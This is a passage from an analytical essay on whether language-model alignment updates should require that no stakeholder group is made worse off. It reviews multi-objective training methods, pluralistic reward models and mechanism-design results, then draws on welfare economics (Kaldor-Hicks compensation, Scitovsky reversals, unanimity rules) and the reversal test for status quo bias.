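Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), makes such crossings possible by waiving penalties. Like PAMA, it works with each word's advantages on the different objectives. Suppose a word has a negative advantage on one objective, while the weighted total of its advantages on the others is S, which is at least zero. PLC multiplies the negative advantage by

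2 / (1 + e^(S/τ)),

where the setting τ controls how quickly the penalty fades. If S is zero, the penalty counts in full. If S is large, it almost disappears.

With two equally weighted objectives, S is the other objective's advantage. If τ = 0.5, one of the settings Tan and colleagues list, and a word has advantages of 2 and −1, PAMA would leave the word alone, while a plain weighted sum would reinforce it with strength 0.5. PLC shrinks the penalty to 0.04 and reinforces the word with strength 0.98, so the second objective has almost no effect.

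The size of the loss has no effect on the waiver. If the advantages are 1 and −3, the weighted sum is −1, so ordinary training would discourage the word. PLC multiplies the −3 by 0.24, which raises the total to 0.14, so it encourages the word even though one objective loses three times what the other gains.

Tan and colleagues try to justify the waiver by distinguishing traps from good stopping points. They call a stationary point a trap if it has a significant "coalition surplus", meaning that the other objectives could together improve quickly if one objective were allowed to fall. But at the stationary points they consider, the weighted gradients cancel:

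w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ = 0.

If we leave out objective k, the remaining gradients add up to −wₖgₖ. The other objectives therefore gain fastest from a step directly against gₖ, and the surplus is wₖ|gₖ|. This is positive whenever objective k has any slope, that is, whenever the objectives conflict.

A true Pareto optimum can therefore have as large a surplus as a trap. The example on the plane shows this when it includes only groups A and B, each with a weight of one half. At every point between their ideals, A's score rises at rate 1 in one direction and B's rises at rate 1 in the other, so the surplus is 0.5. All these points are Pareto optimal for A and B, so no other point, however distant, would raise one group's score without lowering the other's. Because the surplus is the same along the whole line, no threshold for it could separate the good points from the bad.

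The paper also contains a proof that a PLC step away from a trap improves the weighted total, though one objective may still lose. The proof assumes that the model starts in a trap, where the total curves upwards in the direction of the step, as it does at the bottom of a valley. At a genuine maximum, the total curves downwards, so the proof does not apply. For example, if we score A and B by minus the squared distance from the model to their ideals, their scores at the midpoint (5, 2) add up to −18, and moving the model by v towards either ideal lowers the total by 2v².

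The experimental results are better than the theory. Tan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, giving the two objectives equal weight. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the answers from 0 to 10. PLC averaged 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness. GAPO, the version of multiple-gradient descent that rescales each gradient, averaged 5.18 and 8.87. The gains were almost the same with a smaller Llama model.

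PLC's result was a Pareto improvement over GAPO's, at least on average. It is less clear that the waiver caused the improvement, because the researchers trained GAPO with a quarter of PLC's learning rate and for two passes through the data instead of one. In a fairer comparison, they also ran PLC without the waiver, and its scores levelled off lower. But without the waiver, PLC is just a weighted sum, which already permits losses. Neither comparison isolates the effect of refusing losses.

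We also can't tell whether PLC left either objective worse than it started, since neither the tables nor the text gives scores for the starting model. In one worrying example, someone asks whether to skip paying a ticket. The base model advises against it, but the PLC model begins with "Yes", calls ticket costs a common form of unfair taxation, and then recommends paying all fees required by law. One answer is weak evidence about the average, but a comparison with the starting model should catch this kind of loss.

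The choice of τ can also shift losses from one objective to another. In a test with humour and helpfulness as objectives, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the humour score from 0.97 to 1.69 and cut the helpfulness score from 1.71 to 0.83. Someone who wanted useful answers would have reason to object, even though changing τ looks like a technical detail.

If valleys of this kind are common, they are a good reason not to apply the Pareto rule to every step, but a developer could still apply it to the finished policy. The developer could let an objective fall during training, with PLC or another method, and accept the result only if every objective ended at or above its baseline.

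### Gains for simulated minorities and majorities

Zhao and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that groups with different tastes can gain together. Their method, PAFO, starts with a reward model personalised to who the user is and what they chose before. Because most of its training data comes from the majority, this model serves as the majority's specialist. The researchers then train copies on minority users' choices to create minority specialists.

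The last step combines these specialists in a single model, which starts as a copy of a minority specialist. For each pair of answers, it learns from the user's actual choice and from the specialist for that user's group. If the specialist gives one answer an 88% chance of being chosen, the combined model learns to give it the same chance. The developer needs to know the users' groups only during training.

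The table shows how often each reward model predicted users' choices correctly. In the first dataset, 100 simulated users each weigh the scores of ten existing reward models differently. The second has 500 simulated users with preferred writing styles.

| Reward model | First dataset: minority | First dataset: majority | Writing styles: minority | Writing styles: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised model | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
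| Extra weight on minority users | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| Penalty for uneven treatment | 71.33% | 90.06% | 69.13% | 78.98% |
| Minority specialist | 86.67% | 74.47% | 82.73% | 49.41% |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

With the personalised model as the baseline, the Pareto rule accepts every model in the first dataset except the minority specialist. In the writing-style data, it accepts only PAFO. Extra weight on minority users helped them at the majority's expense, and the penalty for uneven treatment did the reverse. So how hard a developer searches can matter a lot. A developer with only the simpler methods would have kept the personalised model and might have concluded that no shared gain existed.

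Comparison with the specialist models shows how much accuracy the minority gave up to protect the majority. In the writing-style data, the minority's specialist was 13 points more accurate for them than the personalised model, and PAFO gave them about 5 of those points. In the first dataset, PAFO gave them under 5 of a possible 16 points. A single model might be able to do better than PAFO did. But the minority's specialist would have been no better than a coin toss for the majority in the writing-style data, which is a strong reason not to use it for everyone.

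Some of the gains are also too small to be certain. In the writing-style data, the majority's gain is about 27 of 8,500 comparisons, which could easily be luck. In the first dataset, the minority's gain is 14 of 300. Zhao and colleagues also report only two totals for the five writing styles. Three of those styles make up the minority, so users of one could have lost while users of the other two gained.

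The mathematical argument for PAFO doesn't rule this out. The paper shows that each training step follows a combination of the groups' gradients with nonnegative weights, plus a remainder. Even without the remainder, such a combination can hurt a group, just as adding the gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1) hurt the second objective in the earlier example. The proof that the weights are nonnegative also assumes that a specialist is at least as confident in the user's actual choice as the combined model, which may not hold for every comparison.

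### Preference training across 59 countries

Simulated users have whatever tastes the researchers give them, so comparing models with surveys of real people is useful. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, asked models to answer 160 World Values Survey questions as people from 59 countries would. They scored how closely the models' answers matched the real distribution in each country, with 1 being a perfect match. They measured imbalance by dividing the standard deviation of the countries' scores by their average.

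Nine models had average scores between 0.538 and 0.739, and those with higher averages were not always better balanced. GLM-4-9B was the most accurate, but its scores were among the more uneven. When it answered as Iraqis, its answers to more than half of the questions were closer to real Americans' answers than to real Iraqis'.

The researchers then trained five models on human or GPT preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, using either DPO or GRPO. GRPO has the model write several answers and reinforces those that score above their average. Most of the trained models were no more accurate than before, and in most cases the balance between countries stayed the same or got worse. Accuracy and balance rarely improved together. Human preferences usually preserved accuracy at least as well as GPT's.

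Ordinary preference training therefore can't be relied on to benefit every country by accident. But when Jian and colleagues added a population's answers to three related questions to the prompt, accuracy generally rose and the balance improved for almost every model. With the best-known of their methods for finding related questions, GLM-4-9B's imbalance fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255. Because these gains came from information in the prompt, they don't show that training could have achieved the same.

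An update can improve both accuracy and balance without being a Pareto improvement. Suppose three countries score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.60. Changing the scores to 0.72, 0.70 and 0.70 raises the average and makes them more even, but lowers the first country's score. Changing them to 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60 lowers no country's score but makes them less even. A developer would need each country's result to apply the rule.

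Another of their experiments shows why. They tested versions of Llama 2 further trained on text in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average accuracy rose for all six language groups, by about 1.6% for Arabic. Within the Arabic group, it rose by about 3.4% for Morocco and 0.9% for Egypt but fell by about 1.2% for Jordan. The rule would therefore allow the update if a developer treated Arabic speakers as one group, but not if each country were a separate group, because accuracy fell for Jordan.

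All of these scores measure imitation rather than satisfaction. The preference data did not come from the 59 populations, so the study can't show what would happen if each population had a say in training.

### How much behaviour persists without the rule?

Some of a model's initial behaviour survives any kind of training, so we should attribute a behaviour's survival to the Pareto rule only if the behaviour would have changed without the rule.

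The training algorithm alone can make a large difference. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness with DPO and with GRPO. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, but GRPO reduced it by only 0.020. This 0.139 gap is larger than the 0.119 gap between majority voting and the unanimity filter, even though no rater or group had a veto in the DPO or GRPO run. A developer who saw only the GRPO result might attribute the small reduction to disagreement among raters rather than to the algorithm.

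Alignment training also often ties a model to its starting point on purpose, through the penalty for drifting away from a reference copy. Suppose a model can either include a warning or leave it out, that including it earns Δ more reward, and that β is the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best policy, then

odds of a warning after training = odds before training × e^(Δ/β).

If Δ/β is 2, training multiplies the odds of a warning by 7.4. A model that included warnings 30% of the time then includes them 76% of the time, but one that included them 1% of the time reaches only 7%. This happens even if every group wants the warning equally, so a behaviour that is rare in the initial model can stay rare without anybody blocking it.

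Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses a related calculation to ask how far instructions can move a model after training. Park assumes that the developer's training sets a limit on how much the model's recommendations can diverge from its usual ones. If the model normally recommends an option with probability p, reversing the recommendation requires a divergence of at least

−½ ln(4p(1 − p)).

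This is 0.51 if p is 90%, 1.61 if it is 99% and 2.76 if it is 99.9%. A limit of 1 would allow instructions to reverse the first recommendation but not the other two. The same formula applies to training if the developer caps the divergence from the reference copy.

To test whether real models are this rigid, Park gave them 20 two-option decisions and varied the context to put pressure on their usual choice. After alignment training, a Llama model was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the context provided a legitimate reason. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least about as rigid. In a second task, the models ranked the stakeholders in a decision. Alignment training changed whom Llama favoured but did not make it neutral.

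Training can thus overturn the priorities that a model learned from its original text, and instructions may then fail to change the new priorities. I suggested earlier that a developer could get around the groups' vetoes by rewriting the model's instructions. Park's results suggest that this may not work well for strongly trained behaviours. If a developer adopts the Pareto rule after a first round of alignment training, a group whose preferred update is vetoed may therefore have no easy substitute. But Park varied only the prompts, not the models' parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how far further training could have changed the models' priorities.

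Researchers could measure the rule's effect by taking two initial models that behave differently and training both on the same ratings, once with the rule and once without. On the plane, models that start at (5, 0) and (5, 10) both end at (5, 4) if the developer minimises the average squared distance from the groups' ideals. Under the rule, small steps leave them 6 apart, so the rule accounts for the whole gap. With real language models, the penalty, the algorithm and the limited data would probably leave some gap even without the rule. Only the extra gap under the rule would count as entrenchment, and none of these studies measured it.

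## Could the gainers compensate the losers?

A veto can block an update that helps one group far more than it hurts the others. On the plane, moving the model from (5, 3) to (5, 4) would bring it 1 nearer to C's ideal and only 0.44 farther from A's and B's, yet the Pareto rule forbids the move. If C could compensate A and B for their losses and still be better off, all three groups could accept it. In the 1930s, economists went further and proposed that it might be enough for such compensation to be possible, even if nobody provides it.

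### Tests that require no payment

The dispute began with the Corn Laws, British tariffs on imported grain. Their repeal in 1846 made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that economists have no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Roy Harrod replied that economists could then recommend almost nothing, not even the repeal, and that the economist as an adviser would be "completely stultified". Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, explains that the Pareto criterion is so restrictive in a market economy because almost any reform changes prices, which helps people on one side of the market and hurts those on the other.

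Nicholas Kaldor proposed a compensation test in 1939. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, a reform passes if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor thought that whether the landlords should actually receive anything was a political question. Hicks adopted the same test that year and later added a reversed version, which a reform passes if the losers could not bribe the gainers to give it up and still be better off themselves than under the reform.

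Suppose repeal is worth £10 to a family that buys bread and costs a landowner £6. The family could pay the landowner £7 and keep £3, so repeal passes Kaldor's test. The landowner would pay at most £6 to prevent repeal, and the family would want at least £10 to give it up, so repeal passes Hicks's test too. The tests can disagree because compensation in Kaldor's test comes from redistributing what exists after the reform, while in Hicks's it comes from redistributing what existed before. Lozada's *The Uselessness of Cost-Benefit/Kaldor-Hicks Evaluations in a General Framework* (2021) proves that a change passes Hicks's test exactly when the reverse change fails Kaldor's.

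### Approval in both directions

Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that Kaldor's test can approve a change and then approve undoing it. Take two states of society, each with one possible redistribution:

| State | What groups 1 and 2 get | What they could get after redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| X | (2, 8) | (7, 4) |
| Y | (6, 3) | (3, 9) |

Group 2 loses five points in the move from X to Y. But the move passes, because Y could be redistributed to (3, 9), which both groups prefer to (2, 8) at X. The move back from Y to X also passes, because X could be redistributed to (7, 4), which both groups prefer to (6, 3) at Y.

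Scitovsky's remedy was to require a change to pass both Kaldor's test and Hicks's. Neither move does, so this double test leaves X and Y unranked. But Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, showed that the double test can still produce inconsistent judgments over a series of comparisons. Two more states are enough to make it go in a circle:

| State | What groups 1 and 2 get | What they could get after redistribution |
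|---|---|---|
| V | (2, 9) | (5, 3) |
| W | (7, 3) | (2, 7) |

The move from X to V is a Pareto improvement. The move from V to Y passes the test because Y could be redistributed to (3, 9), while V could not be redistributed to anything that both groups like as much as (6, 3). The move from Y to W is another Pareto improvement. The move from W back to X then passes because X could be redistributed to (7, 4), which completes a cycle. In 1950, Paul Samuelson proposed comparing all the distributions that each state makes possible, which prevents such cycles but leaves many more pairs of states unranked.

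Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, reply that reversals hardly matter in practice. They argue that if society's productive capacity stays the same, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they get richer. If capacity changes, a reversal requires that society could produce more of one good before the change and more of another after it, but new technology usually lets society produce more of every good. Reversals also disappear if the gainers actually compensate the losers.

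Their proof about inferior goods covers only compensation in a single good. Lozada allows any redistribution and proves that two wasteful ways of sharing the same goods always pass Kaldor's test against each other. For example, suppose Ann and Bob share 10 loaves and 10 tubs of butter, and each person's satisfaction is the square root of their loaves times their tubs. Neither good is inferior. If Ann has 9 loaves and 1 tub and Bob has the rest, each scores 3. If Bob gives her one tub, she scores 4.24 and he scores 2.83. An even split would give each of them 5, more than either scores before or after the transfer, so both the transfer and its reversal pass the test.

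Just and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing the even split in such cases. A developer should likewise look for shared gains before weighing one group's loss against another's gain. The test doesn't require this, and even a change that hurts everyone can pass it. For example, a move from (5, 5) to (4, 4) passes if the new state could be redistributed to (6, 6).

### Compensation that nobody receives

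Even a consistent test would face a moral objection. If the gainers compensate the losers, the change and the payment together are a Pareto improvement, so no new criterion is needed. Without the payment, the losers are simply worse off. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, compare compensation to paying for a car. A sale can benefit both the buyer and the dealer, but that doesn't justify taking the car without paying.

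HET Website describes three answers from defenders of the test. One is to make the gainers compensate the losers, which concedes the objection. Another, which Hicks gave in 1941, is that people who lose from one change will gain from others if society follows the test consistently. The economist Ian Little objected that nothing guarantees this.

Suppose a group either gains 2 points or loses 1 from each of 100 updates. A group that gains half the time ends up 50 points ahead on average and has only about a 0.04% chance of ending below its starting level. A group that loses 70% of the time ends up 10 points behind on average. Hicks's answer works for groups that gain from some updates and lose from others by chance, but a minority with unusual tastes may lose for the same reason every time.

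The last defence is that the test measures only efficiency and that the decision itself is political. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, also reads it as a test of efficiency. This is the most defensible reading, but it means that passing the test is not enough to justify a change. Critics take a similar position. In later work on free trade, Glick and Lozada argue that economists should identify the effects on each group and leave judgments about welfare to political debate.

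Measuring losses in money is also a problem because what people will pay depends on what they have. Glick and Lozada imagine rich drivers and poor pedestrians who both want the right of way at a crossing. The drivers could afford to buy it, so under the test they get it and the pedestrians get nothing. If a developer measured gains by what customers would pay, a large company's mild preference could outweigh something that mattered a great deal to a poor community.

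Hicks thought economists should not ignore the losers, though he never claimed that losers should always be compensated. He wrote that reforms without compensation had left "a roll of victims". He recommended considering every reform together with a measure that would roughly compensate for the losses, and counting the costs of that measure too.

### Paying the slaveholders

Actually compensating losers answers the complaint that they get nothing, but it doesn't settle whether they were entitled to what they lost. In August 1833, the British Parliament passed a law abolishing slavery in the Empire and freeing more than 800,000 people. According to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (2022), a Bank of England paper, the compromise that helped secure abolition included £20 million for slave-owners. HM Treasury (2018) puts this at about 40% of the government's total spending that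 year.

The compensation Britain paid when it abolished slavery came to less than £25 for each person freed, and all of it went to the owners. A project at University College London has documented awards to 46,000 owners, according to its submission to the REF, the national assessment of university research. Fowler (2020) points out in *Britain's Slave Owner Compensation Loan, reparations and tax havenry* that the people who had been enslaved received nothing. Many also had to work for their former owners without pay for up to six more years. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* records that some owners still complained that the money was inadequate.

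If the payment did cover the owners' losses, abolition was a Pareto improvement when we count only the owners and the people they had enslaved, since taxpayers bore the cost. But that conclusion depends on treating the owners as entitled to the profits of forced labour until someone bought them out. If the baseline had been everyone's right to their own labour, the owners would have owed compensation to the people they had enslaved.

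The payment may still have been worth making if abolition would otherwise have come much later. But having a reason to pay people who can block a change doesn't mean they deserve the money. Similarly, if a model starts out flattering one group's political views, making it even-handed would take something away from that group. Offering a benefit in return might win the group's consent, but that wouldn't mean it had a right to the flattery.

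### Bundling updates

Groups can't hand each other satisfaction with a model's answers, so compensation in training has to take some other form. The simplest is to combine updates. In the earlier example, a model had a caution level of 5 in both medical and programming answers. Programmers wanted 5 and 2, while patients wanted 8 and 5. The table shows how much nearer the model comes to each group's ideal, with losses as negative numbers:

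| Update | Programmers | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Raise caution to 6 in medical answers | −0.16 | +1.00 |
| Lower caution to 4 in programming answers | +1.00 | −0.16 |
| Both | +0.76 | +0.76 |

The Pareto rule blocks each update on its own but allows the two together. Each group gets what it wants by making a small concession on something it cares less about. Knut Wicksell and James Buchanan, who wanted public decisions to have near-unanimous support, relied on such packages.

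The developer has to test the combined model, because its effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. Here the sum is 0.84 for each group, but the combined model reaches only 0.76. The developer also has to adopt both updates at once. If it released the first and promised the second, the programmers would be worse off in the meantime, and the patients, already satisfied, could veto the second.

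Bundles also let the developer include changes that no group wants. Suppose it added a third update that made the model recommend the developer's products and left each group 0.5 worse off. The bundle would still leave both groups 0.26 better off, so the rule would accept it, although both would prefer the bundle without the third update. To prevent this, the rule could also require the developer to show that removing any part of the bundle would hurt at least one group.

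Trading works only if the groups care about different things. Changes to caution and directness cannot compensate A and B for the move from (5, 3) to (5, 4), because any combination of them is another point on the same plane, and (5, 3) is already Pareto optimal. The compensation would have to come from something else, such as better answers in the languages that members of A and B speak. The developer would then have to do the extra training, and C would gain without giving anything up.

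Compensation has to reach the members of a group who lose, not just raise the group's average. Sometimes that is impossible. If an update makes the model more willing to help with fraud, the developer can't compensate the future victims, because nobody knows who they will be.

### Payments and honest reports

Money is more flexible, but to set the right payments, the developer needs to know what each group's gains and losses are worth. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies whether groups would report this honestly when they share one model, as hospitals with different specialities might. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The developer then maximises the total reported value, minus a penalty for drifting from the initial model.

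A group might lie about its values because it can gain by doing so. For example, suppose a model includes a warning in half of its answers. Group 1 values an answer at 1 with a warning and 0.4 without, and group 2 values it at 0.2 with a warning and 1 without. If the groups are equal in size and the penalty has strength 1, training on honest reports lowers the share of answers with warnings to 45%. If group 1 instead reports a value of 0 for answers without a warning, the share rises to 55%. The lie raises the model's true average value to group 1 from 0.67 to 0.73 and lowers it for group 2 from 0.64 to 0.56.

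Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group that prefers some answers to others and sees some value in even the worst one can gain by making its least favourite answer look worse than it is, whatever the others report. If the worst answer already has a value of zero, honesty is still usually not the best strategy under certain conditions on the penalty.

Sun and colleagues extend a payment rule named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each group pays for the harm its participation does to the others, which is the difference between the best result they could have had without it and the result they actually get. In the example, group 1 pays 0.04 if it is honest and 0.12 if it lies. Lying gains it 0.06 but raises its payment by 0.08. Sun and colleagues prove that, under this rule, no group can do better than by reporting its preferences and size truthfully,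 whatever the other groups do.

They also tested the rule on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups. The groups cared about harmlessness and humour in one task, and about the quality and faithfulness of summaries in the other. Exaggerating a group's size or making its preferences look more extreme produced a model that suited that group better. Once payments were included, honest reporting gave the best result in every case. To save computation, the researchers chose among blends of already trained models. Calculating exact payments would require an extra training run for each group, and the researchers' suggested shortcuts weaken some guarantees.

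Honest reports are not the same as compensation, however. The groups pay the provider, and the losers receive nothing. Sun and colleagues guarantee that an honest group's net value won't fall below zero, which is a much lower bar than the value of the initial model. In the example, both groups end up worse off than they started, as the third row shows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.700 | 0.600 |
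| Trained model, no payments | 0.670 | 0.640 |
| Trained model, Sun and colleagues' payments | 0.627 | 0.561 |
| Trained model, payments measured from the initial model | 0.705 | 0.605 |

The last row uses a different payment rule. The provider can add to a group's payment any amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report without giving it a reason to lie. So the provider can charge each group for what the others lose relative to the initial model, or pay it for what they gain, counting the drift penalty both times. Group 2 then pays about 0.035 and group 1 receives about 0.035. Honesty is still each group's best strategy, and because the compensation is actually paid, the update is now a Pareto improvement.

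But the payments rarely balance so neatly. If ten groups all gained from an update, the provider would owe each of them the total gain of the other nine. Together, those payments would come to about nine times the whole benefit, before subtracting the penalty. A cheaper rule is hard to find, because Sun and colleagues prove that, for common versions of the penalty, all payment rules that make honesty the best strategy differ only by amounts that don't depend on a group's own report.

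### What a veto is worth

Sun and colleagues' provider maximises a total, so a group gains influence by exaggerating how much it cares. Under the Pareto rule, exaggerating a gain achieves nothing because only the direction of the change matters. But a group can block an update by claiming a loss, and if losers are compensated, it has a reason to overstate that loss.

Suppose an update benefits one group by 10 and harms each of nine others by 1. The gainer could compensate all nine and still be ahead by 1. But if each of the nine asks for 1.2, the total is 10.8, which is more than the gainer would get from the update. Modest exaggeration by each loser is then enough to block an update that could have benefited all ten groups. The problem grows with the number of groups, since each can hope that the others will settle for less.

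A group may also veto an update it likes in order to get a better one. On the plane, moving the model from (5, 0) to (5, 3) would bring it 0.44 nearer to A's and B's ideals, but stopping at (5, 2) would bring it 0.61 nearer. If A and B expect the developer to make another offer, they may veto the move to (5, 3), even though C would much prefer it.

A developer could remove this incentive by making one final offer. A group that can only accept the package or keep the baseline has no reason to reject a real gain. But groups may not believe the offer is final, because developers update their models regularly and a group that refuses can expect another offer. Holding out is easier for an organised group, such as a large customer or a campaign, than for individual raters who don't know what is at stake. False claims of loss would be harder to coordinate if the developer drew raters at random and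 asked them to compare unlabelled answers from the old and new models.

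## Is it a bias to treat the current model as the default?

A veto blocks an update that would leave a group worse off than it is under the current model, while compensation lets the update go ahead and makes up the group's loss. Both measure losses against the current model, as if each group were entitled to what that model gives it. Political theorists have long disputed whether existing laws should be treated this way, and only some of their arguments apply to AI. People come to rely on a model much as they rely on a law, but nobody votes on a model before its developer trains it.

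### Why require everyone's agreement?

In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments should approve public spending only by a near-unanimous vote. His work inspired *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962), which held that the only real measure of an improvement is whether everyone in the group agrees to it. *A Square Peg in a Round Hole* (Vanberg, 2021) explains this reasoning by comparing political decisions to trade. If two people swap goods voluntarily, an observer can conclude that both gained, without having any view about what is good for them. Requiring everyone affected by a political decision to agree to it gives the same assurance.

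But Buchanan and Tullock did not want unanimity for every decision. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future disputes they will be on. As the rule requires more people to agree, this person's expected loss from being overruled falls, reaching zero at unanimity. The time and effort needed to reach a decision increase, steeply so near unanimity, because anyone who has not yet agreed can hold out for most of the gain. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected loss and the effort of reaching decisions.

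Suppose ten groups are choosing a rule for model updates. The cost of deciding is 0.01 if no group has to agree, and it doubles with each group whose agreement the rule requires. For each group that the others may overrule, a group expects to lose 1 point from ordinary updates, such as changes of tone, or 10 points from updates that could do it serious harm:

| Groups that must agree | Cost of deciding | Total cost, ordinary updates | Total cost, harmful updates |
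|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 5.32 | 50.32 |
| 7 | 1.28 | 4.28 | 31.28 |
| 9 | 5.12 | 6.12 | 15.12 |
| 10 | 10.24 | 10.24 | 10.24 |

Requiring seven groups out of ten to agree leads to the smallest losses overall for ordinary updates, and requiring unanimity does so for harmful ones. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expected people to insist on near-unanimity where a decision could seriously harm them. Their example is zoning boards that need almost all the neighbours to consent before letting an owner use land in a new way.

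A developer who tests each group's ratings doesn't have to bargain, which removes part of the cost of deciding. But Buchanan and Tullock also include in that cost the benefits people miss when they fail to agree, and an automatic veto doesn't reduce those losses. Their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, still presents unanimity as the ideal and majority voting as an expedient that people accept only because full agreement is so costly. Everyone might nevertheless agree in advance to use majority voting, and Vanberg expects people to agree unanimously not to require unanimity for everyday decisions.

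The unanimity tradition therefore supports asking the groups to agree on a procedure for updates, which might or might not include vetoes. This is weaker support for a veto over every update than the tradition first appears to give. The groups would also have to agree before they know whom the model suits, because after that the groups it suits have strong reason to demand a veto and the groups it serves badly have strong reason to refuse.

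### Unequal options and unequal people

Critics object that this tradition privileges the status quo. In *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, Munger and Vanberg (2021) divide the objection into two charges, which they think critics have confused with each other.

One objection to the Pareto rule is that it treats the options unequally. In Munger and Vanberg's example, five voters choose between the status quo and an alternative, which needs two thirds of the votes to win. Three prefer the alternative and two prefer the status quo, so the status quo stays. If all five switch sides, a rule that treated the options equally would have to choose the alternative, but under the two-thirds rule the status quo stays again. The Pareto rule favors the status quo even more, since a single group that would lose is enough to keep the current model.

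The other objection is that the Pareto rule treats people unequally, because those who like the status quo can impose it on everyone else. Every group has the same veto, but a veto can only keep things as they are, so it is most useful to the group that the current model already suits.

A rule that accepts only updates that leave no stakeholder worse off favours the current model, but it doesn't necessarily favour any one group of stakeholders. If a developer applied the rule to many separate models, and each group were equally likely to be the one a model suited at the start, the rule would favour no group in the long run. But if most of the training text comes from one group's language and culture, that group may start ahead every time.

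### Keeping the model is also a decision

*The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae, 1975) makes the more basic objection that it is logically impossible to give everyone a right of consent over what happens, because inaction is also a policy choice. Suppose one group refuses to accept a model that gives medical warnings and another refuses to accept a model that doesn't. The developer can give both groups a veto over changes to the current model, but it still has to release one version or the other, so one group gets behaviour it never agreed to. A compromise, such as warning only about dangerous drugs, is a third option that somebody may also refuse.

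Rae also points out that the right to block change would let me keep even my twenty-seventh fur coat when selling it could feed your sick child. He acknowledges that other decision rules have faults too, and that majority voting can also miss changes that would benefit everyone. But he objects to treating consent as a standard that only the unanimity rule meets.

On Rae's reading, Wicksell's default was no spending, rather than the existing state of affairs. His rule required unanimity to continue spending as well as to increase it, so a programme that lost unanimous support would end. A developer could copy this for features that can be switched off, such as a model's memory of past conversations, by keeping them only while every group approves. This approach wouldn't work for caution, because a model has to show some level of caution and none of the possible levels amounts to doing nothing.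 Rae makes the same point about Wicksell's system, which gives no answer on issues other than spending.

Munger and Vanberg take the objection to the status quo seriously, but reply that its critics face an equally hard task. If the existing arrangement has no special standing, critics need a standard for judging whether it, or any change to it, is legitimate. Buchanan doubted that anyone has a standard that doesn't depend on people's agreement. In a 1975 published exchange with the economist Warren Samuels, he asked "who are you and I to impose our private values" on everyone else. Experts may guess that a change would leave everybody better off, but on this view they can test the guess only by asking everybody to agree. Buchanan therefore insisted, unlike the defenders of hypothetical compensation, that gainers actually pay the losers.

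This position is less rigid than it sounds. Buchanan wanted unanimity for choosing rules, and people may unanimously accept rules that later allow a majority to overrule them. Munger and Vanberg also mention a milder reading of his work, in which unanimous agreement is enough to make a change legitimate but isn't always necessary. Stability in the rules is itself useful, because it helps people predict what others will do. A veto also matters less when the people it frustrates can easily leave, although being outvoted matters less then too.

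This is a good reply to a critic who merely prefers a different model, but a weaker one to Rae. If nobody has a standard for judging between two models, nobody can justify keeping the current one on its merits either. The developer also applied its own standard when it selected the training data and decided which version to keep. It would be strange to require everyone's consent to correct a choice that the developer made without anyone's consent.

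### Could both more and less caution be worse?

Defenders of the current model may say it is the default because it is good. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check such claims for status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for something because it preserves the existing state. The paper discusses proposals to raise human intelligence. If someone thinks higher intelligence would have bad consequences overall, we should ask whether lower intelligence would have good ones. Anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level can't be improved on. When a quantity can take many values, only a few are better than all the values near them, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them.

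Suppose a model has a caution level of 5. Its developer thinks that 6 would be worse overall because the model would refuse too many harmless requests, and that 4 would also be worse because the model would help with too many harmful ones. Both judgments may be correct, but the developer then has to explain why 5 is the right balance.

The best answer is that the developer tried several levels and found that 5 worked best. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar argument about the size of the human heart, since natural selection would probably have removed hearts that were much too large or too small. They don't accept it for intelligence, because evolution favours traits that help people to reproduce, which may not make their lives go well, and it adapted us to conditions that no longer exist. The same doubts apply to models. Learning to predict text doesn't push a model towards the level of caution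 that suits its users. Later tuning by the developer does, but a level chosen for a model that only answered questions may be wrong once the model can also send emails and spend money.

Two other answers don't require the present level to be the best. One is that the burden of changing it would outweigh the benefit, as the United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. The other is that a change could go badly wrong. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that they overlook a further way to answer the test, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they claim.

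The Pareto rule can reject both an increase and a decrease for a reason the reversal test doesn't address. Group A wants a caution level of 2, group B wants 8, and the current level is 5. A vetoes an increase to 6, and B vetoes a decrease to 4. Neither group thinks 5 is best, and nobody has made a biased judgment about overall consequences. A defender of the rule can therefore pass the reversal test, but only by giving up the claim that the current level is good, since the same two vetoes would also hold the level at 3 or 7.

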